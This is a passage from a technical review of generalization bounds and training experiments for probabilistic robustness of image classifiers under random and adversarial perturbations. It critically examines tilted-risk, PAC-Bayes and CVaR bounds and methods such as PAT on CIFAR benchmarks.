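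### What the published bounds cover

The results of Viallard and colleagues, of Wang, Gao and Xie, and of Robey and colleagues allow for perturbations. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) and *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) are more recent and cover only training examples or groups of them, not perturbations.

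| Source | Risk | Perturbations? | Main conditions | Error, or examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viallard and colleagues | Averaged and averaged-max | Yes | Two-class majority votes | Error of order 1/√n |
| Wang, Gao and Xie | Per-input R_λ | Yes | Loss in [0, 1], limited weights | Error of order 1/√n |
| Robey and colleagues | Failure on more than a fraction ρ of perturbations | Yes | Specially built set of classifiers | A constant number, against log₂(1/ρ₀) for the worst case |
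| Aminian and colleagues | Tilted empirical risk, negative tilt | No | Finite moment of order 1 + ε | Error of order n^(−ε/(1+ε)) |
| Atbir and colleagues | CVaR and related measures | No | Loss in [0, 1], weights capped at 1/α | Error of order 1/(α√n) for single examples |

The result of Wang, Gao and Xie is the only one of these that concerns the per-input log-exponential risk itself. They use the covering argument, with perturbations limited to a fixed change ρ in each coordinate and an exact average over perturbations. Their examples use the ramp loss, which is 1 for an error and falls in a straight line to 0 as the correct label's lead over the others reaches a chosen margin. For linear classifiers, the main term in their error bound is, apart from constants and logarithms,

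Λ√d (Ψ + √d ρ)/√n

Here d is the number of coordinates, Ψ is the largest length of an input, and Λ is the limit on the size of the weights divided by the margin. For CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ρ = 8/255, the term is about 14Λ. Since the ramp loss never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only if Λ is below about 0.07. The perturbations add only 3% to the term, and the rest comes from the size of the images.

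For neural networks, the bound also grows with the number of layers and with the product of the layers' spectral norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input. Wang, Gao and Xie compare their bounds with known lower bounds and find extra terms that grow with the input dimension d. They call these terms relatively small, but d is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

The temperature η does not appear in the result, so the bound has no factor like e^(λF), which would be large at low temperatures. But for the same reason, the bound cannot be used to show that R_λ has a statistical advantage over the worst case. The proof compares classifiers by the largest difference in their losses over all perturbations, even when R_λ is close to the average. Wang, Gao and Xie describe the bound as similar to those for worst-case training.

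### PAC-Bayes bounds with perturbations

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how much the training data changes a distribution over classifiers, rather than on the number of candidate classifiers. The researcher fixes a prior distribution P before seeing the training set, and training produces a new distribution Q. The bound grows with KL(Q‖P), so the guarantee is tighter when Q is close to P.

Viallard and colleagues apply this to majority votes in which Q sets the voters' weights. For the averaged risk, they bound the average loss of the individual voters on new data by its value on the training set plus

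√( (KL(Q‖P) + log((n + 1)/β)) / (2n) )

The vote's error rate is at most twice this average loss. The number of perturbations per example does not appear in the bound. More perturbations of the same image reduce noise, but they are not independent examples and cannot replace new images.

The bound for the averaged-max risk takes each voter's largest loss among the sampled perturbations and averages these losses over the voters. This requires checking every voter on every perturbation. A looser version uses the largest loss of the vote as a whole and adds a total variation term, which is large when different perturbations fool different voters.

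To tell 1s from 7s, Viallard and colleagues learned the prior and the voters from about 7,000 images and computed the bounds on another 5,000. For the vote trained and tested with noisy PGD, the averaged risk was 0.021 and its bound was 0.065. The averaged-max risk over 100 perturbations was 0.025, with bounds of 0.137 and 0.143. These figures are for voters that output only −1 or +1. When voters could output values in between, the total variation term raised the looser bound to 1.389, which guarantees nothing because the risk cannot exceed 1.

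The experiment fixes the perturbation distribution by attacking the vote defined by the prior, so the guarantee applies to noise around those perturbations. An attacker who targets the final vote may find worse ones.

A similar bound for the per-input log-exponential risk follows with little extra work. Atbir and colleagues restate a standard PAC-Bayes inequality, due to McAllester and Maurer, that holds for any loss between 0 and 1. Dividing R_λ by F gives such a loss for each labelled input. For a classifier drawn at random from Q, the expected per-input risk is then at most its training value plus

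F √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/β)) / (2n) )

With F = 5, n = 50,000, β = 0.05 and a divergence of 500, the margin is 0.36. As in Hoeffding's inequality, λ does not appear in the margin, but the bound requires the exact training value of R_λ.

### Sample complexity when rare failures do not count

Robey and colleagues compare sample complexity, the number of examples needed to find a nearly optimal classifier with high probability, using the 0–1 loss with their tolerance ρ. They prove that for any small ρ₀, there is a set of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀). For these classifiers, a constant number is enough if ρ is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀, as in ordinary learning.

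The gap can be arbitrarily large, but it grows slowly as ρ₀ shrinks. For ρ₀ equal to one in a million, log₂(1/ρ₀) is about 20. Reaching 1,000 would require a ρ₀ of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The set of classifiers also changes with ρ₀, so the theorem shows that such problems exist but does not establish whether image classification is one of them.

The proposition does not cover R_λ, but there is reason to expect similar behavior at moderate λ. With the 0–1 loss, failures on a fraction ρ₀ of perturbations add at most ρ₀(e^λ − 1)/λ to an input's risk. If ρ₀ is one in a million, this bound is about 0.00003 at λ = 5. When λ is well above log(1/ρ₀), which is about 14 here, the same failures add a large amount to the risk, and the problem again resembles worst-case learning.

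### Bounds for tilts over training examples

Aminian and colleagues study negative tilts, which suit data with outliers. The losses can be unbounded because exp(tℓ) stays between 0 and 1 when t is negative, however large the loss ℓ is. When t is positive, exp(tℓ) has no upper bound, so a single very large loss can dominate the estimate.

The main assumption is that the average of ℓ^(1+ε) is finite for some ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 1, the loss ℓ has a finite variance and the error shrinks like 1/√n. With ε = 1/2, it shrinks like n^(−1/3). The theorem covers a finite set of classifiers, and the paper describes how to extend it to infinite sets.

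The error here is the gap between the tilted risk on the training set and the ordinary average loss on new data. The goal is still to estimate the average, and the tilt is a way to do so when the data are erratic. For the gap to vanish, the tilt must shrink as the dataset grows. With a fixed tilt, the bound keeps a term proportional to |t|^ε and a factor that grows exponentially with |t|. When ε = 1 and n = 50,000, |t| must be on the order of 1/√n, or about 0.004. The tilt of −2 in the chemical experiment is far larger in magnitude.

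Atbir and colleagues consider adversaries that reweight examples or groups of examples, such as classes. The adversary must stay within a divergence budget and cannot give any example or group more than 1/α times its original weight. The cap alone gives CVaR, and adding a KL budget gives a capped version of the entropic value-at-risk.

If each group has many examples, the error bound grows like 1/√α and shrinks as the groups get larger. If every example is its own group, this bound fails, and a separate theorem gives an error of order 1/(α√n). That theorem compares the training value with its average over other training sets of the same size. For CVaR, this average is slightly below the true risk because fitting the cut-off μ to each sample lowers the value.

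Atbir and colleagues call the second bound asymptotically tighter than an earlier CVaR bound by Mhammedi and colleagues, which contains an extra factor of order √(log log n). But that factor is only about 1.5 at n = 50,000, and the earlier bound depends on 1/√α, which at α = 1% is ten times smaller than the 1/α in the second bound. In the paper's experiments on four imbalanced datasets, the second bound was still generally tighter, or about equal.

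The cap of 1/α gives another explanation for why the joint logarithm needs so much data. For losses between 0 and F, a joint tilt λ multiplies an example's weight by at most e^(λF). Setting the cap to e^(λF) would leave the tilted distribution unchanged, but the factor 1/α in the bound would then also be e^(λF).

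## What training experiments show

Wang, Gao and Xie trained their image classifiers on R_λ at a single temperature. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026), Zhang and colleagues effectively compared λ = 0.420 with λ = 0.419. Both methods did well against random noise, but neither experiment separates the effect of the exponential from the effect of training on perturbed images.

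### Classifiers trained at one temperature

Wang, Gao and Xie trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and two datasets in the same format, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), for 30 passes through the data. They compared training on R_λ with ordinary training, training on a single-step gradient attack, and training on a 15-step version of that attack.

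Every robust method used the same radius, ρ = 0.45. For R_λ, the tilt was about 1.1 and the gradients came from the multilevel estimator with L = 7.

Wang, Gao and Xie tested the networks on uniform noise and gradient attacks, limiting either the Euclidean length of each perturbation or its largest pixel change, and plotted error rates against perturbation size. On all three datasets, the network trained on R_λ made the fewest errors, and it did especially well at large perturbations. They take this as evidence that heuristic attacks approximate the worst case poorly when perturbations are large.

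The most informative comparison would have been a network trained on uniform noise from the same ball, because that training minimizes R_λ at λ = 0. If ρ limits the Euclidean length, the objective may have been almost the average loss, since the earlier first-order estimate of the penalty was only 0.014. If ρ limits each pixel instead, the estimate is 3.75, but the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.26 in every pixel. Training on noise that heavy could make a network more robust even without the exponential.

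The same paper applies the log-exponential formula to reinforcement learning, in a task where a program moves a cart to balance a pole. Q-learning estimates the future reward Q of each action in each state. The robust version replaces −Q at the next state with its log-exponential average over nearby states, so that low rewards count more. The table gives scores over ten independent trials, in the original task and after a change to its physics.

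| Environment | Ordinary Q-learning | Robust Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 469 ± 19 | 487 ± 9 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 188 ± 29 | 394 ± 12 |
| Pole half as long | 356 ± 29 | 443 ± 10 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 271 ± 21 | 418 ± 14 |

These gains are large compared with the error bars, but they are again measured only against ordinary Q-learning. Plain averaging over nearby states might have produced much of the improvement.

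In a third experiment, the methods set prices from customer data, with the same ρ and η as in the image experiments. In every 50-trial comparison, the regularized method earned more than a worst-case method that used a single-step attack, and the worst-case method generally did worse than ordinary training. Wang, Gao and Xie mainly blame the difficulty of computing the worst case. The worst case may also be too pessimistic a target for this problem, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from this experiment.

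In their earlier Sinkhorn paper, Wang, Gao and Xie tested the Sinkhorn method on adversarial classification with multi-class logistic regression, a linear classifier. They compared it with ordinary training, Wasserstein robust optimization, and a KL method that can reweight training examples but not perturb them. They chose the settings by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the data and checks the result on the rest. In this test and two others, on inventory and investment, they report that the Sinkhorn method did better on new data and took less time than the alternatives.

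Cross-validation makes this a fairer comparison than giving every method the same ρ. But it selects the tilt together with the other settings, so the test does not isolate the tilt's contribution. A linear classifier is also much simpler than a neural network, and its response to perturbations may not predict a network's well.

### The 2026 algorithm

Probabilistic Adversarial Training (PAT) generates one perturbed image for each training image and then weights the resulting losses. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used, the algorithm works as follows on each batch of 256 images:

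1. Start each perturbed image as uniform random noise, unrelated to the original.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel. Then take a step of size 0.3 that lowers the energy 0.3‖δ‖² − 0.42ℓ(δ), after clipping each entry of the gradient to between −1 and 1. Repeat this 100 times, always keeping pixel values between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the loss ℓᵢ of each final image and give it a weight proportional to exp(−βℓᵢ), with β = 0.001. The weights sum to one across the batch.
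4. Update the network to lower the weighted loss, treating the weights as constants.

The second step is the Langevin sampler described earlier. Its exact version would have a tilt of c₂ = 0.42, the coefficient of the loss in the energy.

The weights partly undo this tilt. Their idealized form uses many perturbations of one image and weights them by exp(−c₂ℓ). Since

r × exp(c₂ℓ) × exp(−c₂ℓ) = r

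the weighted gradient converges to the gradient of the average loss under r. The idealized method is therefore training on random noise by a roundabout route.

The algorithm as run differs in two ways. It uses only one perturbation per image, so the weights compare different images instead of different perturbations of one image. It also uses β in place of c₂, because with weights of exp(−0.42ℓ), an image with zero loss would count 67 times as much as an image with loss 10. Zhang and colleagues warn that training would then concentrate on the easiest images.

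An appendix derives what this version optimizes when the batch is large and the sampler is exact. Multiplying the tilted density by exp(−βℓ) leaves a smaller tilt:

λ = c₂ − β = 0.42 − 0.001 = 0.419

The expected update is then the gradient of R_λ at λ = 0.419, averaged over slightly reweighted data. Each training image's weight is proportional to E_r[exp(0.419ℓ)] / E_r[exp(0.42ℓ)], so images that are vulnerable to perturbation get less weight, whereas the joint risk gives hard images more. If no loss exceeds 10, this reduces an image's weight by at most 1%.

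### What the sampler finds

The value λ = 0.419 depends on the assumption of exact sampling, which is far from true at these settings. For small steps of size s, Langevin dynamics samples from exp(−energy) only if the noise has standard deviation √(2s), or 0.77 at s = 0.3. The algorithm's noise is 0.001. With so little noise, the corresponding density is proportional to

exp(−600,000 × energy)

This multiplies c₂ as well, giving an effective tilt of about 250,000. The Gaussian around the original image becomes correspondingly narrow.

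In practice, the sampler is therefore close to ordinary gradient descent on the energy. The distance term alone removes 18% of the remaining gap to the original image at each step, so almost nothing of the starting noise survives 100 steps. The search settles where the two parts of the gradient balance:

δ = (0.42 / 0.6) ∇ℓ(δ) = 0.7 ∇ℓ(δ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the image. The remaining random part has a standard deviation of about 0.0014 per pixel, roughly a third of one gray level in an 8-bit image.

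A point where these terms balance is typically a local maximum of ℓ(δ) − 0.71‖δ‖², which is the same kind of objective as the low-temperature limit described earlier. So PAT is much closer to worst-case training with a distance penalty than to minimizing R_λ at λ = 0.419.

An exact sampler would probably have worked badly with these constants. The distance distribution is proportional to exp(−0.3‖δ‖²), so even the least likely value of a pixel has at least 74% of the density of its original value. Most draws would look like static with a faint trace of the photograph. A tilt of 0.419 would not make them look more like the photograph, since it gives more weight to high losses, and even a difference of 10 in the loss changes the density by a factor of only 66.

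### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives results for WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-100. TRADES and MART are forms of adversarial training that penalize differences between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images. CLP also penalizes these differences, but computes its classification loss on clean images.

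| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Robustness at noise scale 0.1 | Robustness at noise scale 0.2 | Clean accuracy × robustness at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.41% | 0.00% | 25.51% | 6.24% | 4.4% |
| PGD | 49.55% | 24.04% | 92.06% | 58.99% | 29.2% |
| CLP | 52.95% | 19.15% | 90.91% | 56.99% | 30.2% |
| TRADES | 49.85% | 23.01% | 90.64% | 62.03% | 30.9% |
| MART | 42.61% | 24.67% | 92.03% | 66.51% | 28.3% |
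| PAT | 49.95% | 17.26% | 92.28% | 67.12% | 33.5% |

PAT has the highest probabilistic robustness at every noise scale, for both architectures and both datasets. At scale 0.2 on CIFAR-100, it beats PGD training by about eight points but MART by only 0.6. Sampling error alone could explain its lead over MART. The PAT network classifies about 5,000 of the 10,000 test images correctly, so the standard error of its robustness could be as large as 0.7 points.

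The robustness percentages are well above clean accuracy, so they apparently leave out images that the network gets wrong without noise, as in *PRBench*. Multiplying them by clean accuracy, as in the last column, is more favorable to PAT. By this measure, PAT leads the best competing method by 0.9 to 2.6 points at scale 0.2 across the four combinations of architecture and dataset, but trails CLP in all four at scale 0.1, by 0.6 to 2.0 points.

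PAT's gains come with weaker protection against attacks. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under PGD attack is 17.26%, compared with 24.04% for PGD training. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the figures are 32.53% and 45.80%. Zhang and colleagues expect this drop because they consider worst-case training too focused on extreme perturbations.

The shape of the training perturbations may explain the trade-off better. The competing methods were trained with a limit of 8/255 on each pixel change, the same limit as in the attack tests. PAT penalizes Euclidean length, so its perturbations can exceed that limit. Comparing PAT with PGD training under a Euclidean limit would test this explanation. Noise at scale 0.2 is also more than six times as large as the competing methods' training limit, so the largest gains appear far outside the range those methods were trained on.

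The comparison also leaves out training on random noise, although the idealized version of PAT amounts to exactly that. Training on noise would also be much faster than PAT, which needs 100 gradient steps per image, compared with 10 for standard adversarial training. One epoch of PAT on CIFAR-10 takes about seven minutes on an RTX 5090 graphics card, so 100 epochs take nearly 12 hours.

The robustness estimates use 100 random perturbations per image. This is enough for a fairly precise average over thousands of images, but it often misses rare failures on a particular image. If an image fails on one perturbation in a thousand, 100 draws will include no failures about 90% of the time. These rare failures are the main reason to prefer R_λ to the average, and the experiment barely tests for them. The paper also reports accuracies but not R_λ, so it does not show whether training lowered R_λ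 more than the alternatives did.

### Testing the explanation based on weights

Zhang and colleagues attribute PAT's robustness partly to its weights, which they say keep the network from focusing on extreme perturbations. When they trained the same networks without these weights, robustness at scale 0.2 fell from 67.12% to 63.98% for WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-100, and they concluded that the weights are essential.

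But the weights are almost uniform. At β = 0.001, an image with zero loss has

exp(0.001 × 10) ≈ 1.01

times the weight of an image with loss 10. Removing the weights therefore changes the relative influence of these images by 1%, and in the appendix's terms it changes λ from 0.419 to 0.420. It is hard to see how such a small change in the objective could systematically produce a difference of three points.

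Ordinary variation between training runs is a more plausible cause. A tiny change in the first update alters every later one, so two runs with nearly identical objectives can produce quite different networks, as runs with different random seeds do. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so the size of this variation is unknown.

The other ablation results are mixed.

| Dataset and architecture | PAT without weights | PAT | PGD training | PGD training with weights |
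|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 79.81% | 80.62% | 77.03% | 75.97% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 79.25% | 82.19% | 79.98% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.83% | 59.78% | 46.90% | 47.92% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 63.98% | 67.12% | 58.99% | 62.21% |

At noise scale 0.2, robustness is higher with the weights in three of four cases for each of PAT and PGD training. If the weights had no effect, at least three improvements out of four would occur by chance 31% of the time. Results at the smaller noise scales add little independent evidence because they come from the same networks.

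The strangest result comes from training WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, a single-step gradient attack. Adding the weights raised robustness at scale 0.2 from 21.04% to 74.40%, and accuracy under PGD from zero to 42.63%. In the other three FGSM comparisons, the weights lowered robustness at scale 0.2. Single-step training can fail abruptly, leaving a network with no resistance to stronger attacks, and this may have happened in the run without the weights but not in the run with them. Zhang and colleagues also call the FGSM results irregular, but attribute this to a single step exploring too little for the weights to work properly. If these runs used the same β, the 53-point jump is a reason not to attribute any single difference in the table to the weights.

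Most of PAT's advantage remains without the weights. For WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-100, the unweighted version has 63.98% robustness and 50.17% clean accuracy. Their product is 32.1%, which is higher than for any competing method in the earlier table. The advantage is more likely to come from how PAT generates perturbations.

### Is ordinary adversarial training enough?

An improvement from R_λ would matter little if ordinary adversarial training already achieved most of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, examine this using an edition of PRBench that covers 222 networks, seven datasets and ten architectures. They suggest there may be limited practical need for training methods aimed specifically at probabilistic robustness.

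The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AT-PR runs several PGD attacks and trains on the adversarial example with the largest surrounding region of errors. KL-PGD attacks the network by making its predictions differ as much as possible from those on the clean image, then trains with ordinary cross-entropy. The robustness columns use uniform noise and again leave out images that the network misclassifies without noise.

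| Training | Clean accuracy | Robustness at radius 0.03 | Robustness at radius 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 0% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 44.77% | 27 |
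| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 44.01% | 160 |

By this measure, AT-PR produces the most robust network in the table, but PGD training achieves more than 97% of AT-PR's improvement over ordinary training at both radii. PGD training also takes less than a fifth as long as AT-PR and protects slightly better against AutoAttack. CVaR training takes twice as long as PGD training and is less robust on every measure shown, although its clean accuracy is higher.

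As before, multiplying by clean accuracy makes the conclusion less clear. At radius 0.03, even ordinary training then scores higher than KL-PGD, at about 93% versus 87%.

Gaussian noise is also a stronger alternative to adversarial training than uniform noise is. A network trained on Gaussian noise had 93.32% clean accuracy and 85.32% robustness to uniform noise at radius 0.12. The product of the two, its total accuracy, is 79.6%, almost the same as the 79.5% for PGD training. At radius 0.1, Gaussian training leads by 86% to 81%. When the test noise is also Gaussian, Gaussian training leads by 86% to 81% at scale 0.08, but PGD training leads by 77% to 66% at 0.12. So training on random noise can match or beat adversarial training on total accuracy under moderate noise, but it does worse under the heaviest noise.

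The choice of which images to count also affects comparisons between papers. *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* criticizes Robey and colleagues' code for including images that the network gets wrong before any perturbation. Leaving them out isolates the effect of noise on correct predictions, but it can also raise the score of a network that misclassifies difficult images from the start. A user who needs correct answers on noisy images has reason to count both the errors present before the noise and the errors it causes.

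Methods aimed at random perturbations also showed smaller gaps between training and test performance. At radius 0.03, the reported gap in probabilistic robustness was 4.83 points for uniform-noise training and 11.4 points for PGD training. These gaps probably include the difference in clean accuracy between training and test images. They cannot refer to robustness on correctly classified images alone, because PGD's test robustness on those images was 99.63%, which limits its gap to 0.37 points.

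The paper attributes the larger gap to a lack of smoothness in worst-case training. Its bound on the gap contains a term that grows with the perturbation radius, because the worst perturbation can change abruptly when the network's parameters change. R_λ changes more smoothly, but this benefit may shrink at large λ, where the curvature of R_λ can be high.

The benchmark does not report separate results for a log-exponential objective. It groups an existing method that trains on EVaR with CVaR because the two are conceptually similar, and the table has one row for both. A separate comparison would be useful because EVaR and CVaR weight perturbations differently. To show a practical advantage on this benchmark, R_λ would have to beat Gaussian-noise training on total accuracy under moderate noise, or beat KL-PGD when attacks also matter.
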